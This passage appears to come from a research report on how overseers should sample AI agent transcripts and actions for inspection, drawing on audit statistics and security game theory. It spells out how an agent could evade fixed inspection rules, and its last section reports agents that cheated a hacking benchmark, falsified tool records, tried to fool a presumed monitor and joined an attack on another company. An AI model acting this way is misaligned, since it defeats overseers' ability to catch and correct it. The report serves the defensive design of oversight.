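An overseer can read 3,000 runs a month and notices all the harm in them. In the first month, the overseer reads 1,500 random runs from each group. After each month, the overseer retrains the risk model on the harm found and divides the next month's reading between the groups in the same proportion. On average, this happens:

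| Month | Credential runs read | Other runs read | Harmful credential runs found | Other harmful runs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 600 | 48 | 6 |

After two rounds of retraining, 89% of the harm found is in credential runs, although they contain only a third of all harm. The imbalance doubles each month because credential runs are twice as likely to be harmful and also get a growing share of the reading.

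The measured recall is just as misleading. If the overseer used the third month's findings to test a rule that flags every credential run, the rule would seem to catch 48 of 54 harmful runs, or 89%, but its real recall is 33%. If the overseer read strictly from the top of the ranking, they would read only credential runs from the second month on, and the rule's measured recall would be 100%.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that such loops can run away completely. In their model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, a randomly drawn ball decides where a police officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls in the urn and crime rates $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the chance that the next new ball is for neighbourhood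 A is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A+n_B\lambda_B}.$$

This chance depends on both the crime rate and the number of earlier visits. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of visits to B approaches 100%. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls, so nobody can tell from the data that the rates are equal. In a simulation with data from Oakland, the neighbourhood with the most recorded drug crime should have received 56.7% of the visits but eventually received all of them.

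Ensign and colleagues count this as a failure because they want patrols in proportion to crime. An overseer who only wants to find as much harm as possible this month might disagree, because in the example, reading only credential runs would find 60 harmful runs a month instead of 54. But that overseer would misjudge where the harm is and be slow to notice if it changed. If a new model version made 5% of the other runs harmful, the overseer might find out only from an incident.

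Residents report crimes regardless of where the police go. Adding these reports to the simulation reduced the error but didn't remove it. For agents, the closest equivalents are user complaints and production incidents, though both miss harm that nobody notices. Meta's Diff Risk Score is trained on incidents, so it is less exposed to this feedback loop than a model trained on inspections.

Statistical corrections after the fact are unreliable. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard methods for biased samples often fail here, even if the data include everything that influenced the earlier decisions. No correction can recover the harm rate of a kind of run that nobody reads. Inspectors may also have chosen items on a hunch that they didn't record, and as *Learning with Selectively Labeled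 Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out, nobody can adjust for a factor that isn't in the data.

### Too new to be clean

Some labels are missing only because they are late, as with recent code changes whose bugs nobody has found yet. *IRJIT* (2022) describes the usual approach of setting a waiting period. A change counts as faulty as soon as somebody traces a bug to it, and as clean if nobody has by the end of the period. If a bug turns up later, the label changes to faulty.

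*Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites a recommendation to wait 90 days before labeling a change clean, although some bugs took over 11 years to surface. If 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and half of the bugs surface within 90 days, the fault rate will appear to be 5% instead of 10%, and 50 of the 950 changes labeled clean will be faulty. A longer wait gives more accurate labels, but by then the team may have replaced the agent that wrote the code.

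The earliest labels can also be unrepresentative. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), by TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reports that audits tend to close sooner when they find nothing than when they find unpaid tax. The first results therefore make the selection of returns look worse than it is. Something similar probably happens with transcripts, because a reviewer can clear a harmless run in minutes while a suspicious one may take days. A team that counts only finished inspections would then underestimate harm.

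Waiting longer fixes most late labels. It doesn't help with an unread transcript whose harm never comes to light.

### Weighting each finding

An overseer can avoid the selective-labels problem by giving every item a known chance of inspection. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the overseer inspects item $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If $S$ is the set of inspected items and inspectors notice all harm, the estimated number of harmful items is

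$$\hat H=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{h_i}{\pi_i}.$$

This method is inverse-probability weighting, and the formula is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If a harmful item had a 1 in 50 chance of inspection and was inspected, it counts as 50, because on average 49 others like it went unread. The estimate is right on average because each harmful item adds $1/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, so its expected contribution is 1.

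In the third month of the example, the overseer read 24% of the credential runs and 1.5% of the others. The weighted estimate is

$$\frac{48}{0.24}+\frac{6}{0.015}=200+400=600,$$

which is the correct total, correctly divided between the two groups. The same findings had made it look as if 89% of the harm was in credential runs. So it does no damage to read some kinds of run much more than others, as long as the overseer knows the probabilities and uses them.

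Ensign and colleagues' solution is a version of this. If police make 90% of their visits to one of two neighbourhoods, the system discards 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other. In their simulations, the urn then settled at the correct split. Weighting the findings has the same effect without discarding data.

The formula fails for any item that has no chance of inspection, such as one that is exempt or falls below a strict cut-off. Auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder, so a random sample of the actions its classifier checks would give no information about harm in those edits. An overseer has to draw the sample from all the work, before applying any filter.

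Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. If the overseer draws each item independently, its variance is

$$\sum_i h_i\,\frac{1-\pi_i}{\pi_i},$$

where the sum covers all items. In the example, each finding outside the credential runs counts as 67 harmful runs, so one more or one fewer makes a big difference. The standard error is about 160 on a total of 600.

### When the sample contains no harm

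If harm is rare, a random sample will often contain none. That still limits how common harm can be. If a share $p$ of all transcripts is harmful, the chance that $n$ random ones are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

An overseer who reads 3,000 random transcripts and finds none harmful can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all transcripts are harmful. Among ten million transcripts, there could still be anywhere from none to about 10,000 harmful ones.

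This calculation assumes that readers notice all harm. If they notice only a share $d$ of it, the bound becomes $3/(nd)$. If they notice half, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 20,000 transcripts. If they notice only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped in Anthropic's study, the bound rises to 0.74%, or about 74,000 transcripts. An overseer therefore needs an estimate of $d$, for example from planted cases, before drawing any conclusion from a sample in which readers found no harm.

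| Random transcripts, none found harmful | Bound if readers notice all harm | Bound if they notice half | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 5,000 hours |

Random sampling can't rule out a few disasters in a huge archive. The first pass of Anthropic's search for security breaches left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 of them were harmful, Anthropic would have to read about 14 million at random and find no harmful ones. Claude reviewed only 9.2 million.

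An estimate can depend heavily on the detection rate. *Tax Gap* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the IRS nearly doubles its estimate of underreported individual income tax, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, to account for what its auditors miss. The adjustment is meant to account for differences in auditors' skill and experience, so it can't reveal something that all of them miss. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as the usual auditors and generally identified different issues. If the usual auditors tend to miss the issues the specialists found, the adjusted estimate leaves them out too.

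The IRS has trouble checking this because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. An overseer of agents can give the same transcript to a second reader, preferably a different AI model or a person with different expertise.

### How the IRS chooses whom to audit

The IRS runs two kinds of audit. Operational audits target returns that probably understate the tax owed. Research audits cover a random sample of returns, which the IRS uses to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. The IRS also trains a risk score called the Discriminant Function (DIF) on the research audits and uses it to choose returns for operational audits. The results of operational audits don't go back into the DIF score, so the score avoids the kind of loop that Ensign and colleagues describe.

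Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both collect money and estimate the tax gap. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works in four steps:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would bring in.
2. A formula converts each prediction into a positive weight. A setting in the formula controls how much more weight high predictions get.
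3. The method groups returns with similar weights into bins and picks a bin at random. If $\lambda_h$ is the average weight in bin $h$, its chance is $\lambda_h/\sum_k\lambda_k$.
4. It picks a random return from that bin.

Risky returns get more audits, but every return has a known chance, so inverse-probability weighting works.

The researchers tested this on research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating each year's sample as if it were the whole population. Each method could choose 600 returns a year from over 10,000, and learned the results a year late. Bias here is the average error in the estimated tax adjustment per return over 20 repetitions, and spread is how much that error varied between repetitions (one standard deviation):

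| Method | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

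The last four methods found over three times as much tax as random audits, and the differences among the four could be due to chance. Making a tenth of the audits random cut the bias of the model's estimate by more than half, and Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias.

Henderson and colleagues prefer their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, because public agencies often need unbiased estimates. In a typical year, though, its estimate would be off by about 25%, counting both bias and spread, compared with about 10% for the model's estimate when a tenth of audits are random. Its errors do average out over the years, and it doesn't rely on the model being right, which matters most to an overseer when the model has never seen the kind of harm involved.

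The good result for auditing only the highest predictions probably wouldn't carry over to agents. In this sample, almost half of random audits found at least $200, so even a badly chosen audit often produced a useful example. If one agent run in 10,000 is harmful, inspections chosen by a model will turn up new kinds of harm by accident much less often. The test also doesn't account for how audits affect taxpayers' behaviour.

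Random audits bring in less money than targeted ones, so they are easy to cut. The IRS research sample fell from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. Only 1,500 of those 4,000 were a random sample of all returns, and a model chose the other 2,500 for their high expected tax change. The redesigned sample has included fewer than 500 claims a year for a tax credit for low earners, down from over 2,500. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the tax gap projections for 2022 still draw on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to IRS officials, staff cuts will mean fewer audits and possibly too little data to train new models or retrain old ones.

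The IRS has also built models that look for unusual returns without using past audit results. It still needs audit results to tell whether these models work. TIGTA found that the IRS couldn't readily show whether the models were improving its audits.

### How much to read at random

Random reading finds almost nothing when harm is rare. If one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, an overseer who reads 1,000 random ones a month will find, on average, one harmful transcript every ten months. Guided searches do much better. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that compares groups of agents and shows reviewers any behaviour that is unusually common in one group. In three tests, it led to a confirmed problem within the first four actions reviewed, while random sampling took 6 to 23 times as much reading.

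The objection is right about how to find harm, so most of the review time should go to ranked or guided inspection. But a guided search can't show how much harm it missed, so a random sample is needed to measure that. Random inspection also loses fewer findings than it might seem to. If an overseer moves the last 10% of the reading time from the ranking to a random sample, the overseer skips only the lowest-ranked items that would have been read, and those would have produced the fewest findings. In Henderson and colleagues' test, a 10% random share reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

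Stratified sampling gets more out of the same reading. The overseer divides the work into groups, such as by risk score or tool, and draws a random sample from each. For the most precise estimate of total harm, the number of items from each group should be proportional to $N\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $N$ is the size of the group and $p$ is a rough guess at its harm rate. With the 50,000 runs from before, the overseer's choices include:

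| Credential runs read | Other runs read | Harmful runs found | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 60 | No estimate possible |
| 2,400 | 600 | 54 | About 160 |
| 780 | 2,220 | 38 | About 95 |

The option in the first row finds the most harm but gives no estimate, while the one in the last row gives the most precise estimate. The middle option seems a reasonable compromise, since it provides an estimate with only six fewer findings a month than the first.

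The random share has no single correct size, but an overseer can choose the highest rate of hidden harm they would accept, $p_{\max}$, and calculate the sample size from $n=3/(p_{\max}d)$. If readers notice all harm, 1,000 clean transcripts a month give an upper bound on the harm rate of 0.3% after one month and 0.025% after a year. The yearly figure is valid only if the agent stays the same, so the count should restart with each new model version.

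A bound for all the work can also hide a problem in one part of it. If the overseer divides 3,000 transcripts equally among ten kinds of task and finds no harm, they can only bound the rate of harm for each kind at 1%. Payments and deletions should therefore get a larger share of the sample than routine edits, even if they are a small part of the work.

Random inspection could be especially useful where a risk score lets changes skip human review, as in Meta's RADAR system. If Meta had sent a random 1% of the changes that RADAR landed to human reviewers before landing them, it would have had about 3,300 direct tests of whether people would have caught anything. If the reviewers had found no serious faults, and would have noticed any that were there, the rate of such faults would be below about 0.09%, roughly half the average incident rate in Meta's 2024 test.

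## When the agent knows the ranking

So far, this report has used random inspection to measure the harm that a ranking misses. Random inspection can also reduce that harm if the agent knows how the ranking works and chooses its actions accordingly. Unlike an agent that makes an honest mistake, an agent that wants to do harm unnoticed can look for a harmful action that the ranking scores low.

### Just below the cut-off

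Suppose an overseer inspects every action with a risk score of at least 70 out of 100, and an agent wants to get a confidential file out of the company. Emailing the file would score 90, and uploading it to an outside website 80. Copying it to a folder that a partner company can read would score only 65, so the agent does that. The rule's recall against this agent is zero, even though it may have caught 90% of accidental leaks in the past.

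The overseer could lower the cut-off to 60 and read more, but this would help only until the agent found a route that scored 59. The cut-off still has some value, because it rules out the email and the upload, and the remaining routes may be slower or do less damage. An overseer with a fixed cut-off should therefore work out the worst thing an agent could do below it, which can't be learned from the share of past harm above it.

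Reading the 100 highest-scoring items each day has much the same weakness. The agent doesn't know exactly what the day's cutoff score will be, but it can keep the scores of its harmful actions well below it. It can also raise the cutoff by producing harmless actions with high scores.

### 300 actions and 100 inspections

The alternative is to give each kind of action a probability of inspection and then choose at random. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower observes it before responding. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes a version with guards and attackers. The defender chooses the probability of covering each target. The attacker knows these probabilities, but not where the guards are that day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. Police at Los Angeles airport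 have used a program based on such games to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals have used one to choose which flights to protect.

Suppose an AI agent makes 100 payments, performs 100 deletions and sends 100 messages each day. If nobody catches it, a harmful payment causes a loss of 10, a harmful deletion 6 and a harmful message 2. The overseer can inspect 100 actions before they take effect, and an inspection detects a harmful action with probability 0.8. The agent will make one of the 300 actions harmful and aims to do as much damage as possible.

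If the overseer inspects a share $c$ of a class whose harm costs $L$, the expected loss from one harmful action in that class is

$$L\,(1-0.8\,c).$$

Under a strict ranking, reviewers use all 100 inspections on payments. A harmful payment then has an expected loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2. Nobody reads the deletions, so a harmful deletion causes a loss of 6, and the agent chooses a deletion.

To find a better plan, start with no inspections and always reduce the largest expected loss. Payments come first, and 50 inspections bring their loss down from 10 to 6, level with deletions. From there the two have to fall together, or the agent will pick whichever is higher. Lowering the payment loss by one unit takes 12.5 inspections and lowering the deletion loss by one unit takes about 20.8, which makes 33.3 for both. The remaining 50 inspections therefore lower both losses by 1.5, to 4.5. Payments end up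 with 50 + 18.75 = 68.75 inspections and deletions with 31.25. Messages get none, because even an uninspected harmful message costs only 2. (To inspect 68.75 payments on average, the overseer can inspect 69 on three days out of four and 68 on the other.)

Korzhyk and colleagues give a general formula for this. If $E$ is the expected loss that remains, the coverage of each class that needs any is

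$$c=\frac{L-E}{0.8\,L}.$$

With $E=4.5$, this is 5.5/8 = 68.75% for payments and 1.5/4.8 = 31.25% for deletions, which add up to the 100 inspections available.

The random plan catches less accidental harm than inspecting every payment. Suppose 70% of accidental harm is in payments, 20% in deletions and 10% in messages. Inspecting every payment catches 0.8 × 70% = 56% of the harm, while the random plan catches 0.8 × (0.6875 × 70% + 0.3125 × 20%) = 43.5%.

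| Plan | Payments inspected | Deletions inspected | Messages inspected | Worst expected loss | Accidents caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6 | 56% |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 7.3 | 26.7% |
| Best random plan | 68.75% | 31.25% | 0% | 4.5 | 43.5% |

Random selection has to use probabilities that reflect the losses, because equal shares do worse than the strict ranking in both of the last two columns.

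Compared with the strict ranking, the random plan limits what a deliberate agent can do but is worse at catching accidents. In this example, it raises the average damage from an accident from 2.8 to 4.25, an increase of 1.45, and lowers the average damage from a deliberate attempt by 1.5. So if a deliberate attempt is no worse than an accident of the same kind, the random plan reduces total damage on average only when attempts are about as common as accidents. With current agents, accidents are probably far more common than attempts. But if a deliberate attempt did ten times as much damage, one attempt for every ten accidents would be enough for the random plan to reduce total damage.

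The overseer can also choose a plan halfway between the two, inspecting 84% of payments and 16% of deletions. This plan has a worst expected loss of 5.25 and catches about 50% of accidents.

### Hospital records and network alerts

Researchers first worked on this problem for people who misuse computer systems. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues) covers outside attackers and insiders who abuse their access. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a working day and set off more than 30,000 alerts. Most alerts are false alarms, but a few come from employees looking at records they have no reason to see.

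Yan and colleagues argue that ranking alerts by potential impact is inadequate, because an employee can weigh the benefit of looking at a record against the chance of an audit. Their method chooses the order of the alert types at random and caps how much of the budget each type can use, so that one busy type can't use up the whole day's inspections. They prove that finding the best plan is NP-hard even when the order is fixed and only the caps must be chosen, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their approximate plans still did much better than simpler rules on the hospital's data and on a set of credit applications.

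In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) tested a fixed inspection order on recorded network traffic. They used Suricata, a program that raises alerts about suspicious traffic and gives each type of alert a priority. Their simulated attacker knew the inspection policy and every past inspection, but not the current random draw. To find a good random policy, they repeatedly searched for the best attack on the current policy, then for the best policy against the attacks found so far.

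In the paper's test, inspecting alerts in Suricata's own priority order performed worst. The defender could inspect about 1,000 alerts per half hour, but the top-priority alert types produced about 48,000 false alarms in that time, so lower-priority alerts were never inspected. One of the attacks, Heartbleed, set off only lower-priority alerts, so an attacker could use it without any risk. Dividing the inspections equally among the alert types performed much better, and the learned random policy performed 50% better than equal division. The learned policy also outperformed the others when the attacker chose attacks naively, and it lost only about 5% of its performance when the defender misjudged how many attacks to expect.

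Equal shares beat the fixed order here because Suricata's priorities left serious attacks completely uninspected. The fixed order does better in the payments example because inspecting every payment leaves nothing worse than a deletion uninspected.

### Keeping to the plan

A random inspection plan limits harm only if the overseer carries it out, but an overseer who expects the agent to behave has a reason to skip it and save time.

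In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) calculates what a binding commitment is worth. In his model, an inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the other side sees each inspection as it happens. Suppose there are three days, one inspection and an agent that may break the rules once. If the violation goes undetected, the agent gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches it, the agent loses 1 and the inspector still loses 0.5, because a violation has happened.

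The inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still available on the second day, the inspector uses it with probability 1/3, and if it is still available on the third, the inspector uses it for certain. The overall chances of an inspection on the three days are 25%, 25% and 50%. The last day has the highest chance because the agent can wait until the inspector has no inspection left.

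Without a commitment, the agent sometimes breaks the rules while the inspection is still available, and the inspector's expected loss is 0.8. If the inspector commits to the same probabilities in advance, for example with a public roulette wheel, the agent does best to obey until the inspection has been used. In half of all cases the inspector uses it before the last day and the agent then breaks the rules freely, so the expected loss is 0.5. The improvement comes entirely from the agent's certainty that the inspector will stick to the probabilities. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this inspector leadership.

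Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, study inspectors who can't bind themselves in this way. In their model, such an inspector does best by inspecting at regular, predictable intervals. Overseers of AI agents can bind themselves more easily than most inspectors, because they can have a program make the draws and hold an action until its inspection is complete. They should still avoid using up a monthly budget in the first three weeks, at least if the agent can count inspections.

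### Losses, labels and draws

The worst expected loss of 4.5 depends on several assumptions, and some are safer than others.

The overseer doesn't need to know what the agent wants, because under the random plan no single harmful action has an expected loss above 4.5. An overseer who tries to improve on this by learning the agent's aims from its behaviour can be misled. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, show that an attacker can respond untruthfully while the defender is learning. The defender then normally ends up with a maximin strategy, which limits its worst-case loss and which it could have calculated from its own losses without any learning.

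But the overseer does need to know the losses. If a harmful message really causes a loss of 8 instead of 2, an agent that knows this will choose a message, and the expected loss is 8 under both the random plan and the strict ranking. Moving ten inspections to messages would lower it only to 7.4, but would also give the overseer a random sample for estimating how much harm messages contain, which the best random plan doesn't provide.

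The agent must also be unable to change an action's class. Suppose it can make a harmful payment by asking a supplier in a message to charge the company's account. The harm is then 10 and the chance of inspection is zero. If the agent can disguise any harm as any class, the overseer can do no better than equal shares, with an expected loss of 7.3. The classes should therefore depend on facts the system records itself, such as which tool or account the agent used, not on the agent's description of its actions.

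Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who can choose their own label, such as applicants who understate their savings to qualify for benefits. If a claim pays $y$, an auditor checks it with probability $p$ and a false claim costs the applicant a penalty $F$, then a lie is worth $y-pF$ on average. The auditor makes every tempting lie worth the same small amount $u$ by setting

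$$p=\frac{y-u}{F}.$$

If the penalty is 20, auditing 40% of claims that pay 10 and 20% of claims that pay 6 keeps the value of a lie at 2. Anyone whose honest claim pays more than 2 then prefers to tell the truth. Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, auditors gain nothing by adjusting these rates after seeing how many claims of each kind come in. But the method needs a penalty that the applicant cares about, and it is unclear what that would be for an AI agent.

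Another assumption is that the agent can't predict the draw. A program that skips every third payment inspects about the right share, but it gives no protection if the agent can place the harmful payment among the skipped ones. The random numbers should come from a system that the agent can't read, and the overseer should make the draw after the agent has committed to the action. If inspected actions take noticeably longer and the agent can withdraw them while it waits, it effectively knows the draw.

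The agent can also lower the share of actions inspected in a class by adding harmless ones. If it adds 100 harmless payments, the 68.75 inspections cover only 34% of payments instead of 69%. Yan and colleagues assume that nobody would manipulate the volume of hospital alerts, because the effort would outweigh the benefit of a few undetected violations. That is reasonable for hospital staff, but an AI agent can produce harmless actions with very little effort. An overseer can keep inspecting 69% of payments as their number grows, but then has to find more reading time or limit how many payments the agent can make.

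### More than one attempt

If each attempt has a probability $q$ of detection and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one detection in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

Under the best random plan, $q$ is 0.8 × 68.75% = 55% for payments and 0.8 × 31.25% = 25% for deletions. The last column shows a much lower rate for comparison.

| Attempts | Payments, 55% each | Deletions, 25% each | 1% each |
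|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 91% | 58% | 3% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 94% | 10% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | 63% |

Even modest coverage will therefore usually expose an agent that keeps trying. But the best plan for a single attempt is still a bad plan for an agent that works every day, because the agent may do a lot of damage before it is caught. On average, it succeeds $(1-q)/q$ times before the first detection, which is three times for deletions, for a total loss of 18. Harmful messages are worse because the plan never inspects them, so the agent could send one every day and never be caught.

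To limit the total loss before the first detection, the overseer should make $L(1-q)/q$ equal for all three classes. If this total is $T$, then

$$q=\frac{L}{L+T}.$$

With 100 inspections, the three values of $q$ must add up to 0.8, which gives a $T$ of about 15. The overseer would inspect about 50% of payments, 36% of deletions and 15% of messages. This plan catches only 35% of accidents, and its worst expected loss from one attempt is 6, the same as under the strict ranking. Guarding against a patient agent therefore leaves the overseer less protected against both accidents and single attempts.

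All of this assumes that the overseer stops the agent after the first detection. If the overseer only blocks that action and lets the agent continue, the total has no limit.

The same plan also deters the agent if it minds being caught. An agent that regards detection as a loss of more than about 15 would expect to lose by any harmful action. If the agent doesn't mind being caught, inspection can stop harmful actions but gives it no reason to avoid them.

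*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) lets the overseer choose the size of the penalty as well as the inspection probabilities. In this model, punishment also hurts the overseer. A hospital that fines its staff heavily, for example, may create a fearful workplace and lose productivity. The auditor can inspect only one target, but *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspections and a separate penalty for each target. An AI company could shut an agent down, retrain it or take away its permissions, and each of these would also have some downside for the company. An agent might not change its behaviour to avoid these penalties, so an overseer shouldn't rely on them to deter it.

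### One irreversible act, or many copies

Repeated attempts help the overseer only if the early ones do limited damage. If one deletion could destroy a company's only copy of its customer records, the chance of detection after ten attempts is irrelevant. Under the best random plan, that deletion would succeed 75% of the time.

More inspection has limits here too. If the loss were 1,000 and the overseer inspected every deletion, the expected loss from a harmful one would still be 200, because inspectors miss one in five. Reading the transcript the next day wouldn't reduce that loss. For an act like this, it makes more sense to keep a backup or take away the agent's permission to delete the records.

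Repetition also helps the overseer less when many copies of one agent act at once. If ten copies each attempt a harmful deletion in the same minute, the overseer has a 94% chance of catching at least one, but an average of 7.5 deletions succeed before anyone can react.

The formula also assumes that each inspection has a fresh 80% chance of noticing the harm. Suppose instead that inspectors always notice 80% of tricks and never notice the other 20%. If the agent uses the same trick ten times, the chance of detection is

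$$0.8\times(1-0.6875^{10})\approx 78\%$$

instead of 94%, and further attempts can never raise it above 80%. Copies that share what they learn make this worse, because they can try different tricks and then all switch to one that inspectors have read and passed. Different inspectors with different blind spots would help, as would planted test cases that imitate new tricks.

### Keeping the ranking secret

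An overseer could instead inspect every payment and try to keep the agent from learning this rule. This would still catch 56% of accidents. If the agent doesn't know the rule and aims for the largest loss, it chooses a payment, and the expected loss is 2. If it does know, it chooses a deletion, and the loss is 6. If the agent knows the rule with probability $s$, the expected loss is $2+4s$, which is below 4.5 when $s$ is below 62.5%.

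Secrecy helps less than that suggests, because an agent hardly needs inside information to guess that overseers read payments first. The standard features of risk models are in published research, and Anthropic has publicly described which kinds of action Claude Code's auto mode never checks. An agent can also learn from experience which of its actions get blocked, and a thousand copies that share their experience may uncover a secret that one agent's tests would not. Blocki and colleagues compare audits to encryption, where a good method has to remain secure even if everyone knows how it works.

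Some secrets are easier to keep and more useful. Guo, An and colleagues give the example of a police station with three districts, A, B and C, in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*. An attack on an unprotected district causes a loss of 12 in A or B and 2 in C. The station has one or two patrols each day, with equal probability, and the attacker knows these odds.

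If the police reveal how many patrols they have, their expected loss is 6 on days with one patrol and 1.5 on days with two. They can instead put the second patrol in plain clothes. The attacker then sees one patrol every day and can't tell the days apart, so A and B remain the best targets. On days with two patrols, the police cover both districts completely and lose nothing. On days with one, their expected loss is still 6.

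This result depends on the two sides having opposite interests. Guo and colleagues change one number, so that the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in C. On days with two patrols, the police then do better by openly committing to a plan that makes C slightly more attractive to attackers, which raises their expected gain from zero to 0.5. An overseer who wants to catch a badly behaved agent in the act, somewhere harmless, might have a similar reason to disclose the inspection plan.

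In the police example, the police keep the number of patrols secret. The attacker knows everything else about the game, including how often there are two patrols. An overseer of AI agents could likewise hide how many inspections are available on a given day, while assuming that the agent knows how the draws work.

Reviewers also have little need to find out how much the agent knows before choosing a random plan. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, if each inspection can cover any one target and the attacker strikes only once, the best plan against an attacker who can observe it is also a sound choice against one who can't. The proof doesn't extend to attackers who strike several targets at once. In the payments example, the random plan keeps the expected loss from a single attempt at or below 4.5 whether or not the plan leaks, while a leak of the secret ranking raises the loss from 2 to 6.

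## How inspected agents and people respond in practice

A random inspection plan lets through some accidental harm in return for protection against agents that look for gaps. This is worthwhile only if agents do look for them. In July 2026, over a thousand agents at OpenAI spent days trying to get past a nonexistent check on their transcripts.

### A check that nobody ran

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the case at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

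OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw didn't lead to the flag.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score, but the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a model would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They therefore tried to make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mostly hoping to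 learn how the scoring worked.

At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, agents falsified tool records, so the recorded command or result didn't match what happened. All the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. Agents also edited some logs they could access, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, and the investigators found no case where an agent changed an earlier entry in them.

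The agents adapted to what they believed about the inspection. That belief came from a public paper, which supports the earlier warning against relying on secrecy. The belief was also wrong, so an overseer can't predict an agent's behaviour from the actual inspection rule alone.

In one sense, the imaginary check worked as a deterrent, since it discouraged agents from simply submitting the calculated flag. It was unclear earlier what penalty an AI agent would care about, and a failing score seems to have been one here. But the check also led agents to tamper with records and attack another company. The inspection games in the previous section don't cover this, because their agent can choose which action to make harmful but can't attack the inspection itself.

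### How the investigators chose what to read

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators also had to choose what to inspect. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, but these contained only about 30% of the attack-related activity. OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for the message board's address. Some were already in the first set, so the total was about 1,300.

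To find out what their targeted search had missed, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, though some transcripts had gaps. A random sample can measure what any risk ranking misses in the same way.

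The model GPT-5.6 Sol then searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with transcripts. It rated each relevant entry from 1 to 5 for importance. Other AI agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and the investigators checked selected excerpts by hand.

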